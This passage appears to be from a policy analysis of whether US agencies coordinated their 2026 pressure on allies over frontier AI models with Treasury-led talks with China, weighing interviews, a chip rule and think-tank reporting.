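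Helberg linked the model controls to the coalition in his July interview with the South China Morning Post, saying that the restrictions on Anthropic's models had been meant to protect "the critical infrastructure of our allies" as well as that of the United States. He also described the process for releasing the models safely as something "we" had undertaken. These remarks are good evidence that the State Department was willing to defend the June directive in public. They do little to show that the department helped plan it, because officials routinely defend one another's decisions afterwards, and Kessler told Congress that there had been no interagency review.

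The strongest evidence of coordination is the November chip rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury, which was leading the talks, therefore also helped shape a major control on China days before the presidents met. By then, somebody in the government must have been considering the talks and the chip controls together. But nothing in the announcement connects either of them with the draft letter.

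More evidence from the summer points to separate decisions. The Asia Society's analysts described several agencies "vying for primacy" over frontier models, with none clearly in charge. They wrote that the Office of the National Cyber Director had made a "major power play" to take the lead, and that officials had reportedly told CAISI, the government's main testing body, to stop publishing evaluations while agencies carried out Trump's June order.

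The same analysts noted that Helberg worked closely with Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office. That relationship could have linked the coalition to the White House's AI policy, but neither man appeared to have put much effort into governing frontier models. The State Department also has an arms-control bureau that covers strategic stability and emerging technology, which would have made it a natural choice for part of the dialogue. Bessent led the talks instead because they had grown out of his trade negotiations, so the State Department was asking partners to choose while another department ran the talks with China.

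There are also a few possible signs of disagreement. The official who described the draft letter to Reuters asked for anonymity because of "ongoing internal discussions", so the government had apparently not settled the matter. The White House's denial in September that an AI meeting was planned may be another sign, though it was accurate in a narrow sense.

Treasury or White House officials may have asked the State Department to hold back the letter so that it would not spoil Xi's visit. If so, the talks did undercut the demand that partners choose, because they kept Washington from making it formally. This is speculation, as no official or news report has confirmed it, and the letter was still unsent more than six weeks after Xi went home. The department might instead have been waiting for Shenzhen, decided that the leak was warning enough, or thought better of antagonising Kazakhstan.

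No public statement from the White House, the State Department, the Treasury or Congress has linked the demand on partners to the talks with Beijing. Most likely, officials shared a general aim of keeping America's lead over China but made their main decisions separately between June and August. By November the Treasury's work on the talks was more closely connected to its work on chips. A record of the White House reviewing the draft letter alongside the plans for Xi's visit would be strong evidence of a single policy, but none has become public.

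Partner governments have not publicly commented on the combination of pressure and talks. Some European members had doubts about the San Francisco Declaration and wanted a clear definition of "sensitive technology", according to 三立新聞網's *川習會前夕設「AI抗中防線」 美國拉盟友簽署9國宣言* (2026), a report from Taiwan. Without a definition, a European laboratory cannot tell whether it may discuss model testing with Chinese colleagues, even though Bessent hoped American specialists would do so.

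Partners also have reason to care whether Washington had a single policy. If the president was directing both the pressure and the talks, he could later offer Beijing a concession that hurt the coalition. If the departments were acting separately, a promise from Helberg might not bind Bessent or Lutnick.
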